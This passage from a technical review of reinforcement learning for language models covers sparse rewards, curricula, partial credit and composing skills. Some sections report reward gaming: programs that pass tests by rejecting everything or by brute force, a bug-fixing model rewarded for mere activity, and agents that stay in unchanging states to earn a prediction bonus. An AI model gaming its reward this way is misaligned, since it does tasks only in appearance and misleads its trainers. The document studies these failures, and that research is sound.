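| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

At first only the short problems contribute to learning. As they improve $\Delta$, the longer ones begin to contribute as well.

The table understates the difficulty of a large gap, because $\Delta$ is lower for longer problems at the same point in training. Longer problems list more operations, so the model's attention is more spread out. A preference strong enough to put half the model's attention on the right operation out of 45 would put about 92% on the right one out of five. By the time the model has that preference, it solves the five-operation problems almost perfectly, and their gradient has nearly disappeared.

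Huang and colleagues prove that training then follows one of two patterns, depending on the ratio between one problem length and the next. They call a length visible when the model solves 1% of its problems and mastered when it solves 99%. If the ratio is very large, the model masters one length and then plateaus for a long time before the next becomes visible, after which performance jumps suddenly. They compare this to grokking, in which a model trained on examples suddenly begins to generalize after a long period without improvement. If the ratio is moderate, the next length starts to improve while the model is still learning from the previous one, and the plateaus are much shorter.

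Leaving out factors common to both cases, the plateau for a very large ratio lasts on the order of $d^{\,C-1}$ steps. For a moderate ratio $R$, it lasts at most about

$$d^{\left(1-\frac{C}{C+R}\right)C-1}$$

steps, where $C$ is a constant that reflects how decisively the model applies a single operation. For example, with $C=10$ the exponent falls from 9 to about 0.7 if each length is double the one before. Smaller gaps mean more levels to pass through, but the number of levels grows only logarithmically, so the whole run is still much faster.

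During a long plateau, training on short problems keeps improving the model's attention very slightly, although its scores on them hardly change. This progress may be slower in practice than the theory suggests, because the theory uses exact average gradients. GRPO learns from a problem only when a group of sampled answers includes both right and wrong ones. If the model solves a short problem 99.99% of the time, that happens in fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight.

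According to the theory, a model trained without a mixture can learn problems with up to $C$ operations from outcome rewards alone. Beyond about twice that length, the initial gradient is exponentially small. Supervised fine-tuning can still learn some longer problems because it corrects every step.

Huang and colleagues first checked the predictions on a small version of their task with 96 states. When the model trained on a mix of problems with 5, 15 and 45 operations, it progressed from one length to the next. When the lengths were 5 and 35, success on the longer problems stayed near zero for the whole run. This confirms the predicted plateau but not the jump predicted to follow it.

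They then trained two Qwen models to multiply, rewarding only the exact product. When trained on numbers of a single size, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy on three- and four-digit numbers within 100 steps, but stayed at zero on five-digit numbers for all 1,000 steps. When the training problems covered every size from three to nine digits, accuracy improved on one size after another, and rose somewhat even on nine-digit numbers. When they covered only three, six and nine digits, accuracy plateaued for a long time, and stayed at zero on nine-digit numbers.

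That comparison is a fairly clean test of spacing, since both mixtures had the same easiest and hardest problems. A second comparison, with Qwen3-4B-Base, is harder to interpret because the widely spaced mixture also contained much harder problems. It used problems with 4, 10 and 18 digits, while the closely spaced mixture used problems with 4, 6 and 10.

In all these experiments, harder problems were mainly longer ones that used the same operations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems in other kinds of task may need rarer skills or come from quite different contexts. Just being easier does not make a problem useful for training, as with the two unhelpful kinds of star graph, and the same is true in mathematics.

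*MagicBeanStalk (2026)* describes a test with 98 mathematics problems that a model had failed in every sampled attempt. Without further training, the model solved 78 of them at least once when the prompt also included a simpler subproblem that required one of the skills in the original solution. Its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. Choosing the subproblem required knowing the solution, so the subproblem was partly a hint.

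*POPE (2026)* reports training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a set of hard mathematics problems. With enough ordinary reinforcement learning, the model earned some reward on only about 6% of those it could not solve at first. Adding easy problems to the mixture could cause interference, in which the strategies the model learned on them did not guide its learning on the hard ones.

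## Partial credit when no attempt fully succeeds

Choosing helpful easier problems takes some knowledge of what the hard ones require, and for many tasks no easier problems are available. A trainer can instead keep the hard problems and reward partial progress. Programming suits this approach because the tests that check a program also show how much of the problem it gets right. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a reward can start training on a task the base model never solves.

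### A puzzle language made for the experiment

Manufactoria is a browser game from 2010 in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured segments. One kind of machine removes the front segment and sends the robot down a path that depends on the segment's colour, and another kind adds a segment to the end. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language and wrote new puzzles for it, so no model could have seen either in pre-training.

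The main experiments used 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles of a single type. The program must accept a robot if its tape contains a given run of colours, such as blue, red, red, red, and reject it otherwise. A correct program keeps track of how much of the run it has just seen and falls back to the right point when the next colour doesn't fit. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. One of its failed programs printed in the paper rejects any tape that doesn't start with blue, and also omits the keyword that specifies each machine's type.

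Sun and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, using 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts at each, under three reward schedules:

- With an outcome reward, which paid only for passing every test, training made no progress.
- With a reward equal to the share of tests passed, the reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off. Fewer than 0.01% of attempts passed every test.
- With the share of tests passed as a warm-up and the outcome reward afterwards, the full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed steeply to nearly 100%.

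It isn't surprising that partial credit alone levelled off, because a model can earn part of the reward with a program that detects nothing. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes each test in which rejection is correct. The warm-up still helped because the outcome reward needs very few successes. The model made 768 attempts per step, so even at a success rate of 0.01%, it would write a fully correct program about once every 13 steps, or about 35 times in 450 steps.

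Sun and colleagues call the sudden climb grokking and describe it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. Steady growth would produce much the same curve. Suppose that success depends on one behaviour, which the model uses with probability $q$, and that a single score sets $q$, as in the earlier calculation for competing styles of answer. The gradient on the score is proportional to $q(1-q)$, and a small change in the score changes $q$ by a further factor of $q(1-q)$, so

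$$\frac{dq}{dt}\propto q^2(1-q)^2 .$$

If a model starts with a success rate of 0.1%, its rate stays below 1% for 88% of the time it takes to reach 90%. If the trainer divides advantages by the standard deviation, the exponents fall to 3/2 and the rate is below 1% for 63% of the time. We should therefore expect a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb when rare successes slowly become more common, whether or not there is also a moment of discovery.

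The group tried to shorten the flat stretch before performance improved. When a puzzle was repeated, they included as many as three stored successes alongside the new attempts. Performance began to climb sooner, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. Showing the model which tests its program had failed and letting it continue writing also made the climb start sooner, but training became less stable.

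Easier puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only some types worked. In one experiment, the model trained first on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate types of similar difficulty, and finally on the target puzzles. It almost completely mastered the target puzzles when the intermediate ones involved matching a repeating pattern of colours, but not when they involved reading the colours as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold. This agrees with the star-graph experiments, in which easier problems helped only if they rewarded the behaviour that the hard ones needed.

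### A film quotation and one competition problem

While Manufactoria shows what happened from one very low starting point, Clay and colleagues varied the starting point. In their first task, a model had to reproduce exactly the *Forrest Gump* line about life and a box of chocolates. They measured how often each of four Qwen models wrote the line in 10,000 samples, then made two altered copies of each model, one fine-tuned to write the line more often and one trained to avoid it.

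With an outcome reward, the result depended heavily on the starting chance. The copies that began between 8% and 43% all finished above 92%, and the copies trained to avoid the line stayed at zero. These are the results for the unaltered models:

| Model | Before | After outcome reward | After edit-distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | above 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
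| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Qwen2-7B needed about 40 steps before its reward began to rise. The largest model did worst because it never produced the line. Qwen2-7B failed completely after Clay and colleagues trained it to stop producing the line, so the difference can't come only from the choice of model. By their own figures, the model that started near 0.5% reached 10%, although they describe it as failing entirely. A longer run might have taken it further.

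The edit-distance reward gives credit for a near miss. Let $D$ be the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the model's text into the target, and $n$ the length of the longer of the two. The reward is

$$r = 1-\frac{D}{n}.$$

Partial credit helped the two models that started at 0.48% and 0.31%, though neither came close to succeeding reliably. But it adds little reward for fixing the last mistake. The target is 68 characters long, so a text with one wrong letter already earns 0.985, and correcting that letter adds only 0.015. This is probably why Clay and colleagues found that a copy of Qwen3-1.7B with a good starting chance of success did worse with this reward than with the outcome reward.

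The second task was a single AIME problem, which was to count the pairs of integers from −100 to 100 that satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. The left side factors into $(4x-3y)(3x+2y)$. The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is $51+67-1=117$.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave this answer in 3.9% of attempts before training. The outcome reward raised that to only 10.2%, although a similar starting rate had been enough for the quotation, so there is evidently no single rate above which training works. A partial-credit reward raised the rate to 92.2%. Another language model checked each attempt for five milestones, from setting up the factorisation to subtracting the pair counted twice. They were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, so attempts that stopped early earned little. An attempt that answered 118 by forgetting the overlap earned 0.6,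 and the right answer earned 1. Attempts lost credit for repeating the same reasoning or for not putting the final answer in a box.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviours that the base model almost never produces. Their results support this when the starting success rate is low, but not when it is zero. Every model that started at 0.00% ended at 0.00%, even with partial credit. In the AIME version of that test, the average reward rose to about 0.6 even though the model never gave the right answer. They interpret this as relearning the intermediate steps. But because they had trained the model to avoid the correct solution, it may also have settled on the answer 118, which receives a reward of exactly 0.6.

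The researchers also wrote the milestones with access to the full solution, and trained and tested the model on the same problem. So the experiment shows how well partial credit can work when someone already knows every step, but a developer with thousands of unsolved problems doesn't have that knowledge.

### What tells one failure from another

Partial credit can start training because it gives different scores to attempts that all fail, as in the earlier example of a five-step problem. On the AIME problem, an attempt that answers 118 receives far more credit than one that only sets up the factorisation. Training therefore favours the attempt that came closer, and later attempts tend to get closer to a full solution.

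The same holds outside mathematics. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes training a model to rewrite search queries. Under a right-or-wrong reward, all eight attempts earned nothing in 18% of groups. A graded reward could still give a higher score to a rewrite that recovered the key name than to one that lost it.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved how much this variation matters. They studied rewards that stand in for human preferences, but the result covers any reward. Under exact policy-gradient training, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

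$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where the variance measures how much the reward differs among the answers $y$ that the starting model gives to a problem $x$. For an outcome reward with success rate $p$ the variance is $p(1-p)$, so when successes are rare, making them a thousand times rarer raises this minimum tenfold. The real wait can be much longer, since a trainer that samples a few attempts may see no success at all.

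A reward must vary between attempts and also rank better attempts above worse ones, which Razin and colleagues call accuracy. They show that a reward can have either property without the other. A perfectly accurate reward that gives the likely answers nearly the same score can teach more slowly than an inaccurate one that scores them far apart. A reward with plenty of variation can also change the model quickly without improving it, if the reward is inaccurate.

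### Programs that pass most tests by the wrong method

Ordinary programming problems show how this happens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models on 3,521 problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench, two collections of programming exercises. They compared an outcome reward with the share of tests passed and kept everything else the same. Besides GRPO they used RLOO, a similar method that compares each attempt with the average of the others. These are the scores on 403 test problems after 768 steps:

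| Model and method | Pass@1, outcome reward | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, outcome reward | Pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

In the first pairing, partial credit gave faster progress early in training, but the advantage disappeared. Pass@16 finished about two points lower with partial credit in all four rows. Any one of those gaps could be noise, but it is less likely that all of them are.

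The two rewards also led to success on nearly the same problems. For the first model, the two runs had the same result on 97% of the training problems, and each run alone solved about half of the other 97 problems. A warm-up like the one in Manufactoria, with 256 steps of partial credit before the outcome reward, reached 40.6% pass@1 and 57.8% pass@16, about the same as the outcome reward alone. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help either.

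A shortage of variation in reward can't be the reason, because 77.5% of the groups with any difference in reward contained at least three distinct values. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the direction of the updates. They took 392 problems on which every attempt in a group had failed, obtained a correct program for each from a stronger model, and measured whether one GRPO update made that program more likely. The update hardly changed the program's probability when the group contained only failed attempts with partial credit, but clearly raised it when they added a reworded correct solution to the group.

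Within a group, some attempts raised the probability of the correct program and others lowered it. In one problem, the program must replace each number in a grid with the product of all the other original numbers, modulo 12,345. A brute-force attempt multiplied all the numbers together and then divided the enormous result, and it passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another attempt used a sound method but failed more tests because of a small error. Partial credit therefore rewarded the brute-force attempt and penalised the one with the sound method.

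To see how common this was, the group had a language model sort the failed programs into those that needed a small repair and those that took a wrong or hopelessly slow approach. Both kinds appeared for 318 problems. In 36.5% of these, the best-scoring program with a wrong or slow approach passed more tests than the best repairable one. The figure stayed between 29% and 37% with other instructions and a second judge.

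This is good evidence that, on such problems, the number of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to a solution. The probe is less conclusive than it looks, because it tracks a single step towards one particular correct program, and the model might have been moving towards a different one. Either way, changing the formula would not fix the ranking. *RefineRL* (2026) proposes squaring the share of tests passed before the first failure, so that a program that passes half the tests before failing one earns 0.25 instead of 0.5, but the brute-force program would still earn about 0.71.

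Partial credit can also use more tokens than its benefit justifies. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested step rewards estimated from sampled continuations on mathematics problems that a model could already sometimes solve. Compared with plain GRPO, training with these rewards did slightly better at an equal number of updates but finished 14.3 points behind at an equal number of generated tokens.

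### Credit for activity

A program that passes 84% of its tests has done part of the task, but some schemes reward much less. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, a total of 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. Passing tests earns the remaining 0.4. A program that prints one meaningless word therefore earns 0.6, while a nearly correct one that crashes on a misspelt variable earns 0.2. Rewarding these early steps makes sense for a model that often produces no output, but it gives the model no information about how to solve the problem.

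Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix about 280 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in public software. The model ran commands and edited files in a sealed environment, and its changes were then checked with the project's own tests. With an outcome reward and no safeguards, the model's output shrank to about four tokens within 30 steps.

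Over five more runs, Verma lowered the learning rate, added measures to keep the model's output varied, and gave partial credit for the length of the output, running commands, producing output and changing the code. The last run stayed stable for 146 steps, but the average reward fell from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at the end. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model fixed essentially no more bugs than before.

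Verma concludes that partial credit removed the groups in which every attempt scored zero, but rewarded the model for activity instead of for repairing bugs. He also blames the small number of bugs, a final reward that couldn't show which of about ten commands had mattered, and the limits of a 14-billion-parameter model. The runs don't show how much each cause contributed. Either a model too weak for the task or a reward that never favoured a better repair over a worse one would explain the flat result.

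Making such a reward small does not make it safe. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained models on household tasks in a text-based game, with 10 points for completing the task. The models could also earn a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. Write $s_i$ for the bonus that attempt $i$ earns and $\lambda$ for its weight. If every attempt in a group fails and the bonus is the main difference between them, dividing by the standard deviation gives

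$$A_i=\frac{\lambda(s_i-\bar s)}{\lambda\,\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s},$$

and the weight cancels. A bonus a hundred times smaller has the same effect, just as one formatting slip received a full-sized penalty in the Llama run on competition problems.

Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and success fell to 1% or less with all of them. Predictions became almost perfect, because a model can easily predict its next observation if it stays in a situation where nothing changes. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of training without the bonus, but no version of the bonus raised success measurably above that level.

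### Why the puzzle runs could take off

The starting success rate explains part of the difference between Manufactoria and the ordinary programming problems. Li and colleagues' main model had solved 77% of its training problems at least once by the end of training with the outcome reward, so it had successes to learn from on most problems and little need for partial credit. On the rest, a warm-up should still have helped if it worked as it did in Manufactoria.

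The number of attempts per skill probably matters here. In Li and colleagues' run, the model made roughly 220 attempts at each problem (about 14 rounds of 16), and many of the problems need different methods. In the Manufactoria run, the model made about 345,000 attempts during the flat stretch alone, on puzzles that all require the same kind of program. A rare success on one puzzle could therefore help with all the others, as a success on one rule did in the chest game.

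The software-repair run had neither advantage, since its bugs were varied and it had very few successes. It was also short. The Manufactoria run's full-pass rate was still below 1% 146 steps after the warm-up, and someone who stopped it then might have called it a failure. But more steps alone would probably not have made the repair run succeed while most of its reward came from activity.

Even a shared skill and a long run are not always enough. Sun and colleagues gave the same model the same kind of warm-up on a harder type of Manufactoria puzzle, where the program must put given colours at the front of the tape. The share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no attempt passed them all. Machines in this language can add segments only at the end of the tape, so a correct program has to add the new colours there, move the whole original tape behind them one segment at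 a time, and stop at the right point. A program that gets most of this right still produces the wrong tape for most inputs, so it probably passed few more tests than a program that got almost none of it right.

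## Combining two operations that a model can each perform

A hard problem may consist of steps that a model can already do one at a time, as Prakash and Buvanesh suggested for large star graphs. If training only has to combine such steps, a developer could teach each one separately, then use reinforcement learning to train the model to combine them. Experiments with very simple operations show when this works.

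### String functions with meaningless names

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that each change a piece of text in a fixed way, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another doubles every letter. Applying them to "tihess" in that order gives "tihes" and then "ttiihheess", while the opposite order ends with "tihes".

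The group first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. The prompts included the function's code, and the model predicted its output for sample strings. The group kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of the resulting examples, so that it had to learn what each function's name stood for. During reinforcement learning, the prompts gave only the names. The model made 16 attempts per problem and received a reward of 1 for each attempt that gave the exact correct string.

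One copy of the model trained on single functions, another on pairs, and a third on an equal mixture. The tests used functions that had not appeared in reinforcement learning. The copy trained only on single functions reached about 90% accuracy on single functions, but stayed below 25% on pairs and close to zero on longer chains. The two copies whose training included pairs also improved on longer chains, from about 5% to 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four.

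Another language model sorted the model's answers to the three-function problems by type of mistake. Before training on pairs, the model ignored the combination in more than half of its answers, for example by working out only one function, and misread how the functions were nested in more than a third. After training on pairs, it did not ignore the combination in any answer, and its most common mistake was an error within a single function.

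Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model learned a new skill, but reinforcement learning may instead have partly restored a behavior the model had before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 116,000 single-function answers may have taught Llama to stop after one function, just as fine-tuning on bare answers taught it to leave its reasoning section empty in the school-mathematics runs. Testing the original model on nested functions, with their code in view, would help settle this.

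The ability to combine operations also carried over to Countdown, the number puzzle that Gandhi and colleagues used. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on basic Countdown problems and single string functions, then used reinforcement learning on string problems only. Accuracy on Countdown puzzles with three numbers was about 17% before reinforcement learning, 20% after reinforcement learning on single functions, and 35% when it included pairs of functions. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had not been fine-tuned on Countdown failed completely at the puzzles.

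Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs barely improved accuracy on chains of three. Like STaR, it trains only on the model's correct attempts, yet STaR worked about as well as GRPO on parity. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) offers a possible explanation from a task in which a small transformer shortens strings of symbols by fixed rules. Under both GRPO and rejection fine-tuning, the model began to merge several rule applications into one step, but after rejection fine-tuning most of these merged steps were invalid. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to repeat any bad step in a successful attempt, as STaR did on parity at high temperatures, while GRPO discourages steps that are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

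### Practising the parts alone

Other groups have also found that practice on single operations does little to help models combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used operations on lists and other data structures. A single-step problem might be to insert 4 into [1, 2, 3] at position 2, counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined problem might add two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

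Reinforcement learning on single operations made models better at those operations but did not reliably help with combined problems, while training on combined problems improved both. Both kinds of training ran for the same number of steps, so the model trained on combined problems practised more operations in total, which could explain some of its advantage. The extra practice can't explain the result on the hardest task, which was to build a tree by combining entries of a list and then combining the results. Every model was nearly perfect on the single operations in that task, but the model trained only on single operations quickly fell to almost zero on whole trees as the trees grew larger.

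Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, reused the string functions. They fine-tuned a model on worked examples that chained three functions, then tested it on new chains of four. It solved 4.8% of these before reinforcement learning, 14.8% after reinforcement learning on single functions, and 42.6% after reinforcement learning on chains of three.

Training on combined problems worked in all these experiments, but Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a case in *Select and Improve* where it didn't. Their problems used arithmetic on eleven symbols instead of numbers, and in a combined problem the answer to each part was used in the next. When supervised fine-tuning had included two-part problems, reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts greatly improved accuracy on them. Without the two-part examples, accuracy did not improve,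 even though the model could solve the individual parts.

The group says this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One difference is that Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with pairs, many of which their model could already solve given enough attempts, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with at least three parts. Their answers were also easy to guess, since a random choice among eleven symbols is right 9% of the time. Many rewards may therefore have gone to lucky guesses, as they did with the equations whose answer was 0 or 1.

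### A rotation and an addition

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separated the two conditions more cleanly, by measuring both how well a model performs each operation and how often it samples a complete solution. There are only two operations, both on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end. G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 9 becomes 2. Starting from 90214, the sequence G, F, G gives

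$$90214 \xrightarrow{\;G\;} 20214 \xrightarrow{\;F\;} 02142 \xrightarrow{\;G\;} 32142 .$$

Each problem gives a sequence of two to four operations that includes both F and G. A program checks every intermediate string and the final one, and it rewards an attempt only if all of them are correct, so lucky guesses are not a concern.

Qu prepared versions of three small models by supervised fine-tuning. Some versions learned only F, and others learned F and G separately. Qu then gave some of each kind 100 or 300 examples of mixed sequences. Every version went through the same 150 updates of GRPO, with three seeds. These are the single-attempt scores on 150 held-out problems, before and after reinforcement learning:

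| What the model had learned | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, plus 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, plus 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

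The models in the third row performed F and G separately with near-perfect accuracy, but each failed all 9,600 of its attempts at the held-out mixed problems (64 per problem). Errors within the operations were therefore not the only obstacle. Two of the three models also learned nothing from reinforcement learning. This suggests that knowing both operations is not enough when a model never, or almost never, combines them.

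A hundred mixed examples got reinforcement learning started for both Qwen models. But only 22 sequences of two to four operations include both F and G, so 100 examples could show a model nearly all of them. The result is good evidence that a few complete solutions can get reinforcement learning started, but weaker evidence that the model learned to combine operations in general.

After training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 45.2% on single attempts, and its pass@64 was only slightly higher, at 48.2%. Each run must therefore have solved nearly every problem either almost always or almost never. If the same was true of the training problems, few groups of attempts still contained both successes and failures to learn from, and more updates would have added little.

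### Six solved prompts out of 2,000

Gemma improved without any mixed examples, although it too had failed all its attempts on the held-out problems. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each. Reinforcement learning could start from these rare successes.

Qu takes this to suggest that held-out problems can underestimate how often a model will be rewarded in training. Chance alone could explain the zero, since if 0.3% of problems are solvable in 64 attempts, a random set of 150 will include none of them about 64% of the time. Held-out problems are still the right test of what a model has learned, but it makes sense to sample the training prompts, and many more than 150 of them, to find out whether training can get started.

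The two Qwen models that stayed at zero may only have needed a longer run, like some of the switches in the chest game. An average success rate as high as about 1 in 3,000 could still produce 9,600 failures and no successes. Gemma's 47.6% is a mean over three seeds, and with successes this rare, some of its runs may have gone much better than others.

### Three states and a remedy for each

Qu proposes measuring two things before training. One is whether the model samples complete solutions, measured by pass@k at the largest affordable number of attempts. The other is whether it can perform each part when a prompt names the operation and supplies the right starting point. If the model performs part $j$ correctly with probability $q_j$, its score for the parts is

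$$\hat c=\min_j q_j ,$$

because one unreliable part is enough to spoil a solution. Together the two measurements suggest three states:

| State | Complete solutions | Separate parts | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Sampled | Reliable | Ordinary reinforcement learning with an outcome reward |
| Composition-limited | Rare or never sampled | Reliable | Reinforcement learning if some attempts earn a reward; otherwise worked combinations, easier problems, hints or partial credit |
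| Acquisition-limited | Rare or never sampled | At least one missing or unreliable | Teach the missing parts first, by mid-training or supervised fine-tuning |

In a fourth possible combination, a model solves whole problems but fails on the supposed parts. Qu treats this as a reason to doubt the measurement, since the model may be using a different method or relying on memorized answers.

To tell whether combining the operations is the obstacle, Qu proposes giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes. If it finishes much more often than it does without those steps, that suggests it has trouble getting through the whole sequence by itself. Qu doesn't report results from this test.

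The boundaries between the states depend on the length of the run, and Qu offers no rule for setting the thresholds. For real problems, someone also has to decide what the parts of a solution are. A mathematical proof, for example, can usually be divided in several ways.

### Whether measuring the parts adds anything

Qu acknowledges that the experiments have not yet shown that measuring the parts predicts more than sampling full solutions does. If we predict that a checkpoint will improve when it solved at least one held-out problem beforehand, we are right for 17 of the 18 checkpoints, with Gemma as the exception. If we predict improvement when the model can perform both F and G separately, we are right for only 13. Both counts include three checkpoints with F and 100 mixed examples that stayed at zero.

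The models that had learned F and then seen 300 mixed examples show why. They got at most 1% right when applying G by itself, yet they used G correctly within some longer sequences, and reinforcement learning raised their scores to between 17% and 40%. Testing each operation separately would have classified them as acquisition-limited, and a developer who followed the suggested remedy would have taught them G again before trying reinforcement learning.

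Being able to perform both operations may still matter when a model has produced no complete solution, but the evidence is a single case. Among the nine checkpoints with no held-out success, one of the three that could perform both operations improved, and none of the other six did.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, provide stronger evidence that the separate skills matter. Their questions about invented people required a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to combine facts it had memorized with facts in the prompt. They fine-tuned one version on the two skills separately and others on a small number of combined questions, chosen so that all versions started with similar accuracy. After the same reinforcement learning on combined questions, the version trained on the separate skills nearly doubled its accuracy, while the others hardly improved.

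Having both skills can therefore predict more than single-attempt accuracy does. But the version with separate skills already answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions correctly, so it had plenty of complete solutions to learn from. The group matched the versions on single-attempt accuracy but not on pass@k, which Kang and colleagues found to be the better predictor. A model with both skills may occasionally succeed on a wider range of questions, and repeated sampling would also detect that.

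## Whether training goes beyond what the base model can sample

Rare successes like those of Qu's Gemma model make it hard to say when reinforcement learning has added an ability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving the base model hundreds of attempts at each problem and checking whether the trained model could solve any that the base model could not.

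### Where the curves cross

The mathematics comparisons covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO produced most of the trained versions, using GSM8K and MATH and rewarding only correct answers. Yue and colleagues also compared models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and the prompts included no worked examples.

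With one attempt, the trained models were well ahead. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science questions, the base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

The group also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and followed it over 450 steps, testing it on 821 others:

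| Steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions because both are averages over problems. Suppose training raises the success rate on 90 problems from 20% to 60% and lowers it on another 10 from 2% to 0.01%. Pass@1 then rises from 18% to 54%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 90%.

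Yue and colleagues give two further reasons for concluding that the trained models' reasoning ability is "bounded by the base model". On AIME 2024, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems were under the base model, and found that they were among the responses the base model was most likely to write.

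The crossing curves are solid evidence about these models, but they don't fully justify the word "bounded". Two problems are very few for a claim about all reasoning paths. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed, and the base model solved four that the trained model had missed. The loss of coverage is also less uniform than the summary suggests. It was clear after longer training, but in a comparison of six training algorithms, pass@256 on the test problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model, and all six finished slightly above the base model on MATH-500.

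The run also had little chance to preserve rare successes. At 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each, 450 steps give about 230 attempts per training problem. If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, the run would produce about one success on it at that rate, yet the problem would have a 63% chance of counting as solved under pass@256.

### Lucky guesses, lost variety and unfinished answers

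Lucky guesses probably inflate pass@k on AIME without fully explaining why the base and trained models' curves cross. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To test whether models were guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one in 5 of 6 clear cases and the trained model in 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the curves also cross on programming problems, where a guess almost never passes every test.

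Another possibility is that the trained model still has its old abilities but repeats itself, so extra attempts add little. The group raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output had the same entropy as the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. Adding a small KL penalty lowered pass@128 and left pass@1 about the same. In *Echo Chamber*, however, a stronger penalty had preserved pass@64.

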